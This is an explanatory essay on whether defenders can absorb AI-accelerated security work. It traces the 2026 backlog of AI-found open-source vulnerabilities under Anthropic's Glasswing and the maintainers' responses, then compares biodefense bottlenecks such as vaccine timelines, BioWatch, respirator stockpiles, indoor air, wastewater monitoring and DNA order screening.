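Experts told Axios they expect defenders to see the benefits of AI two to three years after attackers start to automate. Organisations with unpatched machines on the internet are likely to suffer most in that period, including many that Murphy and Stone thought had been safe because nobody was interested in attacking them. Education accounted for 204 of the 440 systems in the printing-software campaign, probably because schools and universities often buy that software.

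## What happened in 2026 when AI found software flaws faster than people could fix them?

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders the kind of head start that supporters of defensive acceleration had asked for. It had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it gave only those defenders access. The effort, called Project Glasswing, is the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether defenders can use a head start.

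### How the project works

Glasswing began with about 50 partners, many of them large technology and finance companies, which used the model to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic later extended access to 150 more organisations. Anthropic itself searches open-source software, which many other products contain. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update Anthropic published on 22 May, reports that the company had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects by then.

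When the model finds a possible flaw in an open-source project, one of six outside security firms usually tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report. The project's maintainers then have to understand the report, write a patch and release it. Anthropic normally publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. Some maintainers prefer not to wait for the outside firms, so Anthropic sends them unchecked findings directly.

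Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations to open-source organisations, according to TechInformed. The credits pay for computing, but a volunteer can't use them to take a month off work to fix flaws. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, said at the launch that maintainers were already under strain, partly from AI-generated bug reports.

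Glasswing is an imperfect test because it has no comparison group and nobody knows exactly how long the partners' head start lasted. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) recounts that Anthropic released a version with safeguards, Claude Fable 5, in June. The US government soon applied export controls to it. If the safeguards worked, attackers did not gain the full ability then, but they may have had something nearly as good all along. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, the head start was shorter than it looked.

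### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks its open-source findings. The table compares the figures for 2 November with those for 22 May, which come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026).

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside firms had reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
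| Share of those that the firms judged real | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers had acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The November reports went to 680 projects. Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws, up from 6% in May, but the number of unpatched flaws had tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. These rates are a and r in Faghani's backlog equation, so the backlog grew by about 18 flaws a day. If Anthropic had stopped reporting in November, maintainers working at the same rate would have needed nearly four more years to clear the backlog.

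These rates are approximate because the November totals leave out many duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company found it had reported many flaws more than once and stopped counting the extra reports. Maintainers still received them, so their workload grew by more than 21 a day.

Anthropic said in May that many reports were still within the 90-day window and that it expected many more patches soon. Some of the November backlog was also recent, but maintainers had by then had the 1,596 reports sent by 22 May for more than five months. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, maintainers had fixed only about 39% of them. The true share is lower if any of the patches were for later reports, though removing duplicates from the 1,596 would raise it somewhat.

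Maintainers seem to fix dangerous flaws first. By 22 May they had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws that Anthropic counted as high or critical in severity (14%), compared with 22 of the other 1,066 (about 2%). The backlog was therefore less dangerous than its size suggests, but most of the serious flaws were still unpatched.

The share of reports that maintainers acknowledged fell from 91% to 71%. Some of the later reports had probably arrived too recently to be acknowledged. Sending more reports to maintainers who could not keep up with the earlier ones would also naturally lower the share.

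Findings also wait in a queue at Anthropic before it reports them. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 by that route. Some of the rest were duplicates or flaws that maintainers would not fix. Anthropic says many others are real but it lacks the capacity to report them, and it calls human review "the rate limiting step". The May figures suggest that faster review would mostly have moved flaws from Anthropic's queue to the maintainers'.

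### The dispute over the figures

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, the security company that doubts the danger of Anthropic's findings, concludes that fixing has almost stopped. He relies on a public list of the flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, which showed 202 fixed in early September and only 217 in November.

The dashboard figures show a different trend. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted that the dashboard listed 421 patches in September. By November it listed 629, an increase of 208, while the ledger showed an increase of 15. Patches therefore arrived at a steady three or four a day both before and after September, and the pace did not rise to match the reports.

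In *Glasswing*, written for the German site KIberblick, Cornelißen (2026) compared the two counts of fixed flaws. Anthropic's count of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The ledger lists only 217 of those as "fixed". Anthropic thinks even 629 may be too low, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and the company has to search for the patch. VulnCheck counted 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in the international catalogue of vulnerabilities, which also suggests that 217 is too low, because projects generally publish an entry there when a fix is ready.

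The threefold difference between Anthropic's two public counts is still odd. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, asked the company about the criticism but had no answer by publication. The choice of count makes little difference to the premise of defensive acceleration, because maintainers had patched only 12% of the reported flaws by one count and 4% by the other.

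Garrity also doubts that the findings are as valid and serious as Anthropic suggests. The 94.2% applies only to the candidates that outside firms reviewed, about a sixth of the total, and it includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, he found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's own data also show a gap: reviewers agreed with Claude's rating for 62.4% of the 1,752 findings it had rated high or critical. Claude evidently exaggerates severity, and a maintainer who trusted its ratings would treat too many reports as urgent. But Claude rated a very large number of findings high or critical, and more than half of those ratings were about right.

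Both sides have a commercial interest. VulnCheck sells data that help companies decide which vulnerabilities matter, and Garrity's articles end by promoting it. Anthropic sells the models, and gains if people believe they are powerful and that defenders need them. Yet the two companies largely agree about the bottleneck. Anthropic (2026), announcing a new security programme in October, said that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

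### Maintainers who asked for fewer reports

By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down. The best-documented case of overload is curl, a free data-transfer tool that a vast number of other programs and devices use. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in early June that security reports had kept him from reviewing other people's improvements to the program.

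The project then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, describes almost immediate relief. Maintainers took holidays, tidied the documentation and returned to neglected parts of the program. No emergency occurred. Stenberg had promised to keep supporting paying customers during the break, but no companies were worried enough to sign up for support. He thought the pause was unlikely to have helped attackers, but admitted he did not yet know.

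The reports came back. In his newsletter *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that by 9 October curl had 24 vulnerabilities to fix in its next version, a record for the project. The release cycle was two weeks shorter than usual because the team had brought the release forward because of a flaw it rated high in severity, only the third since 2021. Later that month, about ten new reports arrived each day.

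In response, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that from 26 October people should publicly post reports of curl flaws of low or medium severity. Reports of more serious flaws would stay private until a fix was ready. More than 90% of recent submissions had fallen below that threshold. Publishing a report lets anyone help to assess and fix the flaw, and spares the maintainers from handling it in private, but it also lets attackers read about the flaw before a patch exists. In terms of the condition D < H + A, curl gave up its small head start on minor flaws in the hope of reducing D for all of them. That seems sensible if the team rates severity correctly, but somebody may combine two minor flaws into a serious attack.

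The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects that much of the web depends on, followed curl's example and halted its security operations from 17 September to 6 October to protect volunteers from burnout. Gascón (2026), writing from inside the team in *Newsletter #017*, says that no emergency arose during this pause either. The foundation published 34 vulnerabilities in September, its highest monthly total so far, although it stopped work on the 17th. By late October it had published 146 in 2026, compared with three in all of 2025. In its *Security Policy* (2026), the foundation announces another pause from 18 December to 4 January.

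Two quiet pauses suggest that most reports can wait a few weeks, but they do not show that waiting is safe, because one serious flaw at the wrong time could have changed the result. VulnCheck attributes only 442 catalogue entries to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. Gascón cites figures showing that the catalogue had grown by 86,430 entries by 25 October, more than twice as many as by the same date in 2025. If Anthropic had held back its reports, other people with AI tools would have kept sending theirs.

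### Organisations that fixed their own code

Mozilla, by contrast, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Mozilla controls nearly every step between finding a flaw and protecting users, because it pays engineers who know the code, decides when to release a new version, and can update most users' browsers automatically.

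Ordinary business customers also patched flaws quickly. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that searches a company's code and proposes fixes, customers used one of Anthropic's publicly available models to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is about 100 a day, roughly 30 times the rate at which open-source maintainers patched the flaws Anthropic reported. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to businesses owning the code they fix. They can change it when they like, whereas an open-source fix usually needs a volunteer and a period of coordinated secrecy.

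The comparison makes the businesses look somewhat better than it should. Anthropic does not say how many customers there were or how many flaws they left unfixed, and a mistake in one company's private program is often easier to repair than one in a library that millions of programs use. Mozilla and the other early partners were also unusually capable organisations. Their results show that AI can help a strong software team absorb a large number of findings, as Cohen and Levinthal would have expected, but they are little help in predicting what a county hospital would do with the same tool.

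Fast repairs by software makers also create work for their customers. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expects its own releases to keep growing for some time. A hospital that buys from both has to install all of these patches.

### Can AI check the reports?

The main counterargument is that AI can also clear the backlog. If a model can find a flaw, it should also be able to confirm it, write and test a patch, and perhaps install it. On this view, the backlog of 2026 is temporary and arose because discovery was automated before the later steps.

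Checking has improved. A year or two ago, most AI-generated reports were worthless, and maintainers spent hours establishing that they were. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. In OSS Scanner, the service it announced on 8 October, AI agents check one another's findings without human review, and maintainers receive a bundle of reports by email. Each report explains a suspected flaw and includes a reproducer, a small program or input that triggers it. Where possible, the model also proposes a patch.

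Before the launch, professional testers assessed 97 findings that an early version of the scanner had rated high or critical. Eighty-five met Anthropic's standard for a report, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was wrong (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). An engineer at OpenSSL, which makes widely used encryption software, told Anthropic that a report with a working exploit is "basically job done for an engineer" because the engineer can verify it immediately.

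The testers worked for Anthropic and looked only at findings with the highest ratings. Results from individual projects vary more. The developers of the encryption library wolfSSL received 74 reports and judged all but two valid, though only five led to entries in the vulnerability catalogue. Curl joined the scheme at the end of October and soon received 45 reports in one email (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). By the time VulnCheck looked, the curl team had published 34 of them. Of those, it had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and not yet decided on nine.

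The scanner had rated 44 of the 45 reports as low in severity and one as medium, so this is not evidence that it raises false alarms about serious flaws. It does show that work remains in judging whether a bug counts as a vulnerability, which depends on what a project promises its users. If a program is meant to read only files that its owner trusts, a crash caused by a malicious file may be harmless. A model that can demonstrate the crash may still be wrong about what the project promises, and Anthropic acknowledges that this has happened. Maintainers can now give the scanner written guidance on which inputs to distrust and how to rate severity, which should help.

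Human reviewers had checked only about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 candidate flaws that Anthropic's models had found in six months. Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, argues that the service moves this bottleneck from Anthropic to the volunteers who also have to write the fixes. Its terms make maintainers responsible for checking every report and patch, and cap Anthropic's total liability at $1,000. Unreviewed reports have no 90-day deadline, which is easier on maintainers, but a serious flaw may sit unnoticed in an inbox because nobody has a set date to follow up.

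Joining is voluntary, and many maintainers had already asked for the unchecked findings. But Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says that the service is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. A library that two people maintain in the evenings stays in the slower queue and waits for a human reviewer. This spares them more reports than they could handle, but it also means that the faster service goes to the projects that needed it least, much as free research in Cohen and Levinthal's equation goes mostly to firms that already have expertise.

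### Can AI write and test the patches?

When Anthropic began reporting flaws earlier in 2026, its researchers wrote the patches by hand. Claude Security now drafts a patch for each confirmed flaw. A person still has to approve it, and Anthropic's *Claude Security* tells customers that "Nothing ships without your approval." The more than 2,100 patches from business users are good evidence that this arrangement works for people who own their code and can read the draft.

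Counts of patched flaws are weaker evidence about the quality of the draft patches, because they leave out the drafts that engineers rejected and do not show how many accepted patches engineers had to correct first or how many later broke something. The company behind OSS Scanner warns in its terms that proposed patches may be incomplete or may "impair or break functionality". This is a legal precaution, not a measurement, but the company evidently does not expect maintainers to accept the patches unread.

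Maintainers have good reason to read AI-written patches. In his newsletter of 24 October 2026, Stenberg reports a steep rise in code changes written partly with AI. He does not mind AI-assisted changes if they are good, but the quality was uneven, and he suspects that some contributors did not understand what they had sent. Curl now allows each contributor only two open proposals at a time, whether or not they use AI. The submitted changes came from the public, not from Anthropic's strongest models, so they probably understate what AI can do. They still show that when patches are easy to produce, they can create a second queue, of patches awaiting review.

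A reproducer makes part of the testing easy. If it crashed the program before the patch and no longer does, the patch probably blocks that way of triggering the flaw. It is harder to show that the patch changed nothing else, which matters because other people's software may depend on the old behaviour, sometimes without anyone at the project knowing. An AI system can run a project's existing tests and write more, but it cannot test the patch against a customer's private program that it has never seen.

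Maintainers also need to patch older versions that people still use. For curl's October release, Stenberg adapted the fixes for all 24 flaws to three older versions he still supports. That could mean up to 72 separate changes, and somebody had to check each one. This looks like work that AI could speed up considerably, since it is repetitive and the correct result is known from the first patch.

Some of the delay comes from procedure, which projects can simplify without better AI models. The team behind Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, cut its security release process from 36 steps to seven in the spring of 2026, according to the OpenJS Foundation's *OpenJS Security Update Q2 2026* (2026). It used the shorter process for a release that fixed 18 vulnerabilities. It also added an AI tool to help sort incoming reports. A project with 36 manual steps would gain little from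 an instant patch until it shortened its own release process.

Of the steps people still do, future models could change approval the most. Maintainers insist on reading patches because AI still makes mistakes and because they will have to answer for the result. If AI drafts become reliable enough, reading each one may add so little safety that a project decides to stop. Open-source projects already run automated tests that block bad changes, so they could start by accepting certain kinds of small patches without review. Each project would still make that decision itself, and many users might object after CrowdStrike's faulty update.

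### Shared clearing houses

Companies searching the same open-source library often find the same flaw. If each reports it separately, the maintainer has to read every report to learn that they all describe one flaw. In June 2026, the software security company Chainguard launched a coalition called Athena to pool findings and share repairs. Its founding members included Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorganChase.

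Members of Chainguard's Athena coalition submit flaws they have found with AI. Chainguard patches the flaws privately and builds repaired versions of the affected software that members can use before the flaws become public, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainguard, JPMorgan, BNY Team Up to Secure Open Source from AI Threats*. Chainguard's chief executive said at the launch that Athena had processed more than 20,000 findings and produced 2,000 patches across 500 projects (Help Net Security, *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches*). Three weeks later, Chainguard (2026) reported over 40,000 findings, 42% of them of high or critical severity.

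All these figures come from Chainguard, which sells repaired versions of open-source software. If they are right, the coalition had produced one patch for every ten findings by its launch, about the same as Glasswing's ratio of patches to reports. The two ratios measure different things, because Athena's findings may include many duplicates and one patch can fix several findings. But a well-funded group with professional engineers and the newest AI also seems to have taken in findings much faster than it fixed them.

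The arrangement protects members first. A bank in the coalition can run the repaired library while a small hospital that uses the same library waits for the public release. Secrecy is also harder to keep among dozens of companies, and attackers may now be able to find a flaw from a vague rumour about it. Members of Athena accept these risks so that a patch is ready on the day the flaw becomes public, which also benefits everyone else.

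The Linux Foundation's Akrites, a similar effort, aims to get fixes into the original project so that companies do not each maintain their own version. Its supporters want maintainers to stay in control but recognise that some are overwhelmed or unreachable, and that others have not touched a project for years. In a comment published by the Linux Foundation, Chainguard's chief executive described the remaining work as "making sure there's always someone on the other end". AI can write a patch for an abandoned library, but somebody with the authority to publish it has to take responsibility for the project.

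### Can AI install the patches?

Even the 629 patches in Anthropic's count may not protect many people yet. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once maintainers release a fix, and notes that the fix may not be widely installed. If the flaw is in a library, many users must first wait for vendors to rebuild their products with the new version, as the owners of industrial control systems did after Heartbleed.

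In October, a Node.js fix may have left some users exposed even after they installed it. Anyone could recover eight secret keys belonging to eMudhra, one of the authorities that issue website certificates, so Node.js released new versions that no longer trusted two of the company's main certificates. This protected many users, but others had set Node.js to use the operating system's list of trusted certificates, or a list of their own, which might still include those two. Gascón therefore wrote a further change that makes Node.js reject the eight keys whichever list is in use. Users would still have to install the new version, but they would not have to check how their servers were set up.

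Athena's organisers also want to block attacks in the network before they reach the vulnerable program. CX Today's *Athena Coalition Aims to Keep AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Out of Customer-Facing Systems* describes a plan in which users might never learn that they had been at risk. Blocking attacks this way is the best prospect for protecting organisations that can't patch quickly, because a few network companies could act for thousands of customers. It works only for attacks that pass through those companies' equipment and a filter can recognise. It would do little against an intruder already inside a water company's network.

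At most other organisations, an AI system could install patches only if somebody gave it access to the machines and permission to restart them. It would also need a list of the machines and the times when each can safely stop, which many hospitals and utilities don't have. Anthropic's October programme offers operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks its frontier models, along with engineers who will work on site.

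## Does defence against biological attack meet the same limit?

A browser maker can protect most of its users within three weeks by sending out an update. Vaccines and air filters take longer because factories have to make them and people have to transport them and inject or install them. AI can speed up some of these steps much more than others.

### Why biology favours the attacker

In August 2025 the research organisation RAND published an analysis by Casey Aveggio and colleagues of the offence-defence balance in biology. It found five asymmetries, four of which favour the attacker (summarised in Turner, 2025, *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*).

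- **Speed:** A contagious germ copies itself and spreads, while a vaccine has to go through testing, approval, manufacture and distribution.
- **Cost:** Making a dangerous germ might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, whereas vaccines, stockpiles and permanent response staff cost billions.
- **Number of threats:** An attacker can choose any of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or an engineered variant. Defenders have to prepare for all of them.
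- **Failure:** An attacker can fail and try again, but a single pathogen that gets past the defenders could cause a global catastrophe.
- **Resources:** Defenders have more money and better laboratories, and they can share knowledge openly while attackers have to hide. This is their one advantage, and it may shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper.

The cost comparison seems the least convincing of these. It compares the cost of one successful germ with the cost of protecting everybody, and leaves out failed attempts such as Aum Shinrikyo's. Vaccine factories and hospitals also justify part of their cost by preventing and treating natural disease. Speed matters most for contagious germs, and less for one like anthrax, which can kill many people but rarely spreads between them.

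Attackers have rarely used biological weapons, which is odd if their advantages are so large. CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, says in a workshop summary that there is "no good explanation" for this. Technical barriers seem low and deterrence seems weak, though attackers may find bombs or chemicals more promising. Without an explanation, it is hard to know how much protection would disappear if AI made the technical work easier.

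The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) also reports that offence currently has the advantage in biology and that AI may increase that advantage, but it cites only one study for this. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a later RAND report's lead author thinks AI has not yet crossed most dangerous thresholds in biology. If so, defenders still have some of the period that Toner calls an adaptation buffer.

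The number of possible pathogens matters much less if a defence works against nearly all of them. A vaccine usually protects against one disease, but a good respirator also filters out germs that nobody has identified. RAND's *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) examines such measures. Unlike a new vaccine, these measures can be ready before an attack, provided somebody has already bought the equipment.

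### Two days to design a vaccine

Scientists published the genome of the Covid virus on 11 January 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design two days later.

| Step for Moderna's vaccine | Time taken | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Published genome to vaccine design | 2 days | Almost nothing in this case |
| Design to first volunteer | 63 days | Manufacturing plans and some safety checks |
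| First volunteer to start of the large trial | 133 days | Choice of dose and trial sites, paperwork |
| Start of the large trial to US authorisation | 144 days | Data analysis and review |
| Authorisation to a first dose of any Covid vaccine for half of Americans | About 5 months | Supply planning and scheduling |

Authorisation took 342 days in all, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved less than 1% of that time. If AI had instead halved the two steps between the design and the large trial, the vaccine would have been ready 98 days sooner.

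The large trial is harder to shorten. Volunteers received two injections four weeks apart, and researchers then had to wait until enough of them caught Covid to compare the vaccine with a placebo. American regulators also wanted researchers to follow at least half of the volunteers for two months after the second injection, to look for side effects. AI can help researchers find places where the disease is spreading quickly, which could shorten the wait for cases, but it cannot shorten the two months of follow-up. In a worse emergency, regulators could decide to accept the risk of approving a vaccine with less evidence.

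Covid also makes vaccine design look easier than it often is. Researchers had spent years on related coronaviruses and already knew which part of the virus to copy and how to stabilise it. Nobody has produced an effective HIV vaccine after four decades of trying. For an unfamiliar germ, AI might therefore save years of design work. Bengio and colleagues think using AI to improve detection and develop vaccines and drugs is likely to be a key part of the response. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* notes that OpenAI describes its Rosalind Biodefense programme as defensive acceleration.

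Delivery of COVID-19 vaccines varied widely between countries. By the end of 2021, about three quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. Two years later, the low-income figure had risen to only about a third.

At first this was mainly a problem of supply, because rich countries had bought most of the early doses. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, hoped to deliver two billion doses in 2021 but did not reach its first billion until January 2022. By then, absorptive capacity had become a problem as well. A UNICEF official told the European Parliament that poorer countries had refused more than 100 million doses in December 2021 alone, mostly because the doses were about to expire. Some countries also lacked refrigerators to store them. A health ministry can't use a million doses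 that expire in six weeks unless it already has nurses, transport and people willing to be vaccinated. Low demand caused some of the shortfall, since many people in young populations saw little danger from Covid by 2022.

CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. That would be much faster than 342 days, but if cases double every five days, one becomes about a million in 100 days. Something else has to slow the spread while factories make the vaccine and clinics deliver it.

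### BioWatch

An early alarm would give doctors more time to treat people. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started BioWatch in 2003, after anthrax letters infected 22 people in 2001, killing five. The programme's stated mission is to operate a nationwide system that detects biological agents in the air.

According to GAO's *Biodefense* (2021), a BioWatch machine draws air through a filter for up to 24 hours. A worker then takes up to four hours to collect the filter and drive it to a laboratory. Testing takes up to eight more hours, so the result comes 12 to 36 hours after the machine captures a germ. An instant laboratory test would reduce the maximum only to 28 hours.

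DHS has tried three times to improve its detection of biological agents in the air. In 2003 it began work on a "laboratory-in-a-box" that would test the air automatically and give a result within six hours. It cancelled this in 2014 because the benefits did not clearly justify the cost. It cancelled a more modest upgrade in 2018 and began a third project, BD21, in 2019. BD21 would use machine learning to detect unusual patterns in data from air sensors. Pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can produce sensor readings similar to those from a biological agent, and nobody had used such software to detect an attack in a city.

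Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold* reports that DHS later paused BD21 to assess what it needed. As of March 2024, GAO found that DHS had still not shown it was checking whether the technology was ready before making major decisions about buying it.

The original method is still in use. DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* (2026) offers $35 million to local bodies that will collect filters every day from more than 600 machines. The grants run until July 2031, 28 years after the programme began. Congress has broken up the DHS office that ran BioWatch (Chemical Facility Security News, *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, 2026), and the programme now belongs to FEMA, the federal disaster agency.

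DHS OIG's *Biological Threat Detection and Response Challenges Remain for BioWatch* (2021) found that the programme had machines in only 22 of the 50 states and could detect six of the 14 agents that DHS considered threats. Between 2018 and 2019, it missed 906 samples because machines lost power, sometimes after someone had unplugged them. Local agreements did not require anyone to secure the machines, so federal officials said they could not insist on it.

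Some of these findings are less serious than they sound. About 600 machines collecting daily would have produced nearly 390,000 samples in the period the auditors examined, so 906 is about 0.2% of the total. BioWatch is absent from most states but covers roughly a third of the US population because it concentrates on large cities. The short list of agents is a more serious weakness, since an attacker can choose an agent that is not on it.

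Nobody knows how well BioWatch detects even the agents on its list. DHS officials said it could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) found that DHS had never set the technical requirements needed to test that claim. DHS could not release real agents in a city, so it used test chambers and harmless substitutes. GAO asked DHS to establish what the system could do before paying for upgrades, and eventually closed that recommendation as not implemented.

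An alarm is useful only if people respond to it. BioWatch exercises between 2015 and 2018 found that some laboratories had no backup staff and some local officials did not know what federal help was available. The programme then left full-scale exercises to local authorities, although DHS agreed in 2021 to resume running them. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former officials and other experts, thinks patients arriving at hospitals would probably reveal an attack before BioWatch did, according to HSToday's *DHS BioWatch Can and Should Be Replaced Within Months, Report Urges*.

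BioWatch reached about 30 cities quickly because DHS adapted existing air-monitoring equipment and skipped much of the testing. As a result, DHS had a system whose value it could not measure and which it has been unable to replace.

### Masks in storage

Masks needed no new science, and governments had known for decades that a pandemic would require them. N95 respirators fit closely to the face and filter out at least 95% of the small particles that are hardest to capture. The US Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies, sent out about 85 million N95s during the 2009 flu pandemic, and the government never bought enough to replace them.

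In early March 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators and 30 million looser surgical masks. Officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion N95s in a year, nearly 300 times the number in storage. Nurses wore the same disposable respirator for days, and states bid against one another for shipments from abroad.

The stockpile's managers had a limited budget that also had to cover drugs and vaccines for anthrax, smallpox and other threats. Masks seemed a poor use of the money because factories could supposedly make more when needed. But many of the factories were in China, which needed the masks itself in early 2020, just when other countries wanted them too.

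The government had also paid for the design of a high-speed machine that could make 1.5 million N95 masks a day. A manufacturer delivered the design in 2018, but the health department did not have the machine built. This illustrates Moulange's complaint that people develop a defence and then neglect to put it into use.

A reserve can easily be lost, as California's was. After fears of bird flu in 2006, the state bought about 50 million N95s, along with ventilators and mobile hospitals. In 2011, during a budget crisis, it stopped paying the few million dollars a year needed to maintain the programme. The cut saved money immediately, and there was no obvious reason to regret it until the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020.

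The manufacturer 3M did eventually increase production. It made about two billion respirators in 2020, roughly three times as many as in 2019, but most of the increase came too late for the first wave, when hospitals needed them most.

Reusable respirators might be easier to stockpile. *The Four Pillars*, an essay on preventing catastrophic pandemics, favours elastomeric respirators, which have a rubber-like facepiece and replaceable filters. According to the essay, they cost $20–80 each and are considerably more protective than N95s. It estimates that over six months, reusable respirators cost 10–50 cents per person per day, compared with 25–50 cents for disposable N95s. A government could buy one for each of 50 million essential workers for $1–4 billion. It would still need to get the respirators to the right people and train them in fitting and cleaning, preferably before an outbreak,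 so that a water company, for example, would not have to wait for a delivery while its staff were falling ill.

### How many people have to act?

Other defences can work before anyone knows which germ is spreading, but they depend on very different numbers of people.

| Defence | Who has to act | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner indoor air and germicidal light | Owners of about six million US commercial buildings, plus homes | Voluntary US standard since 2023 |
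| Monitoring of wastewater | Public health agencies and sewage works | US network since 2020; EU countries have until July 2027 to put new monitoring duties into national law |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | A limited number of suppliers | Mostly voluntary; the European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 |

Bengio and colleagues define resilience as society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks, and their examples include DNA screening, early detection and medical stockpiles. They find little evidence of how well such measures work against threats involving AI. Like Nielsen, they expect people to underinvest in protection whose benefits are widely shared.

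**Indoor air.** Filters, ventilation and germicidal light all remove live germs from a room or disable them. If an infected person releases germs at a steady rate and the air is well mixed, their concentration settles at:

C = E / (V × λ)

E is the number of germs released per hour, V is the volume of the room, and λ is the rate at which germs disappear, measured in equivalent air changes per hour. If λ is normally 3 and a filter adds 6, the concentration falls by two thirds. The formula overstates the filter's benefit for two people talking face to face, because one breathes in the other's germs before the filter catches them.

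The effect on an epidemic depends on where people infect one another. Suppose each case would lead to 2.5 others, and half of infections occur in buildings that cut transmission by two thirds. Each case then leads to about 1.7 others. The epidemic still grows, but masks and other measures have to prevent only 40% of the remaining infections to stop it, compared with 60% of infections without the buildings' protection.

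Some hospitals have long used germicidal ultraviolet lamps that shine across the upper part of a room to control tuberculosis. Newer "far-UVC" lamps use a shorter wavelength that barely penetrates skin, so they can shine on the air people are breathing. There is still little evidence of how well germicidal light works in ordinary buildings. A trial in the shared areas of Australian care homes, published in 2025, found no clear benefit on its main measure, although a secondary analysis suggested about 12% fewer infections. Residents could still infect one another in places without lamps.

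American schools are a test of how fast building owners act when they have a reason and money. Congress gave schools about $190 billion in pandemic aid, which they could spend on ventilation among many other things. In a survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in early 2022, only 39% of public schools had replaced or upgraded their heating and ventilation systems, and 28% used high-efficiency portable filters in classrooms. About 70% had inspected their systems, which is easier. A school can plug in a portable filter the day it arrives, so the difficulty of installation alone cannot explain why so few schools used them.

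In 2023, ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard for controlling airborne infection. It specifies how much clean air designers should provide for each person, but owners don't have to follow it unless a local building code or a contract requires them to. AI could help engineers choose equipment for each building, but somebody would still have to pay for the equipment, install it and change the filters. A landlord who does this pays the full cost, while the tenants and their families get most of the benefit.

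Infected people shed traces of many germs into sewage, often before they see a doctor. Samples from one sewage works can provide information about infections among hundreds of thousands of people without testing them individually. The CDC set up a national wastewater monitoring system in September 2020, and within a few years it had grown to more than 1,000 sites covering about 40% of the US population.

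Wastewater monitoring grew quickly because sewage works already existed and often already took samples, but it depends on continued public funding. In its budget request for fiscal year 2026, the White House proposed cutting that funding from about $125 million a year to $25 million. Another weakness is that most routine tests look for particular known germs. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample can reveal unfamiliar ones, and AI may become good at recognising them. Even then, someone has to keep collecting the samples and a health department has to act on the results, and BioWatch had trouble with both.

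Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is legitimate and whether the requested sequence is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Checking orders is valuable even if a dangerous design comes from a tool without safeguards, because the attacker still has to turn the design into physical material.

Members of an industry association that account for roughly 80% of the market have agreed to screen orders. That protects less than 80% coverage would for clean air, because a customer refused by one supplier can try another, which makes screening closer to Varian's weakest-link case. A company that screens also pays for staff and software that a less careful competitor does without. Voluntary agreement is therefore least likely to reach the less careful suppliers, where a refused customer could still place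 an order.

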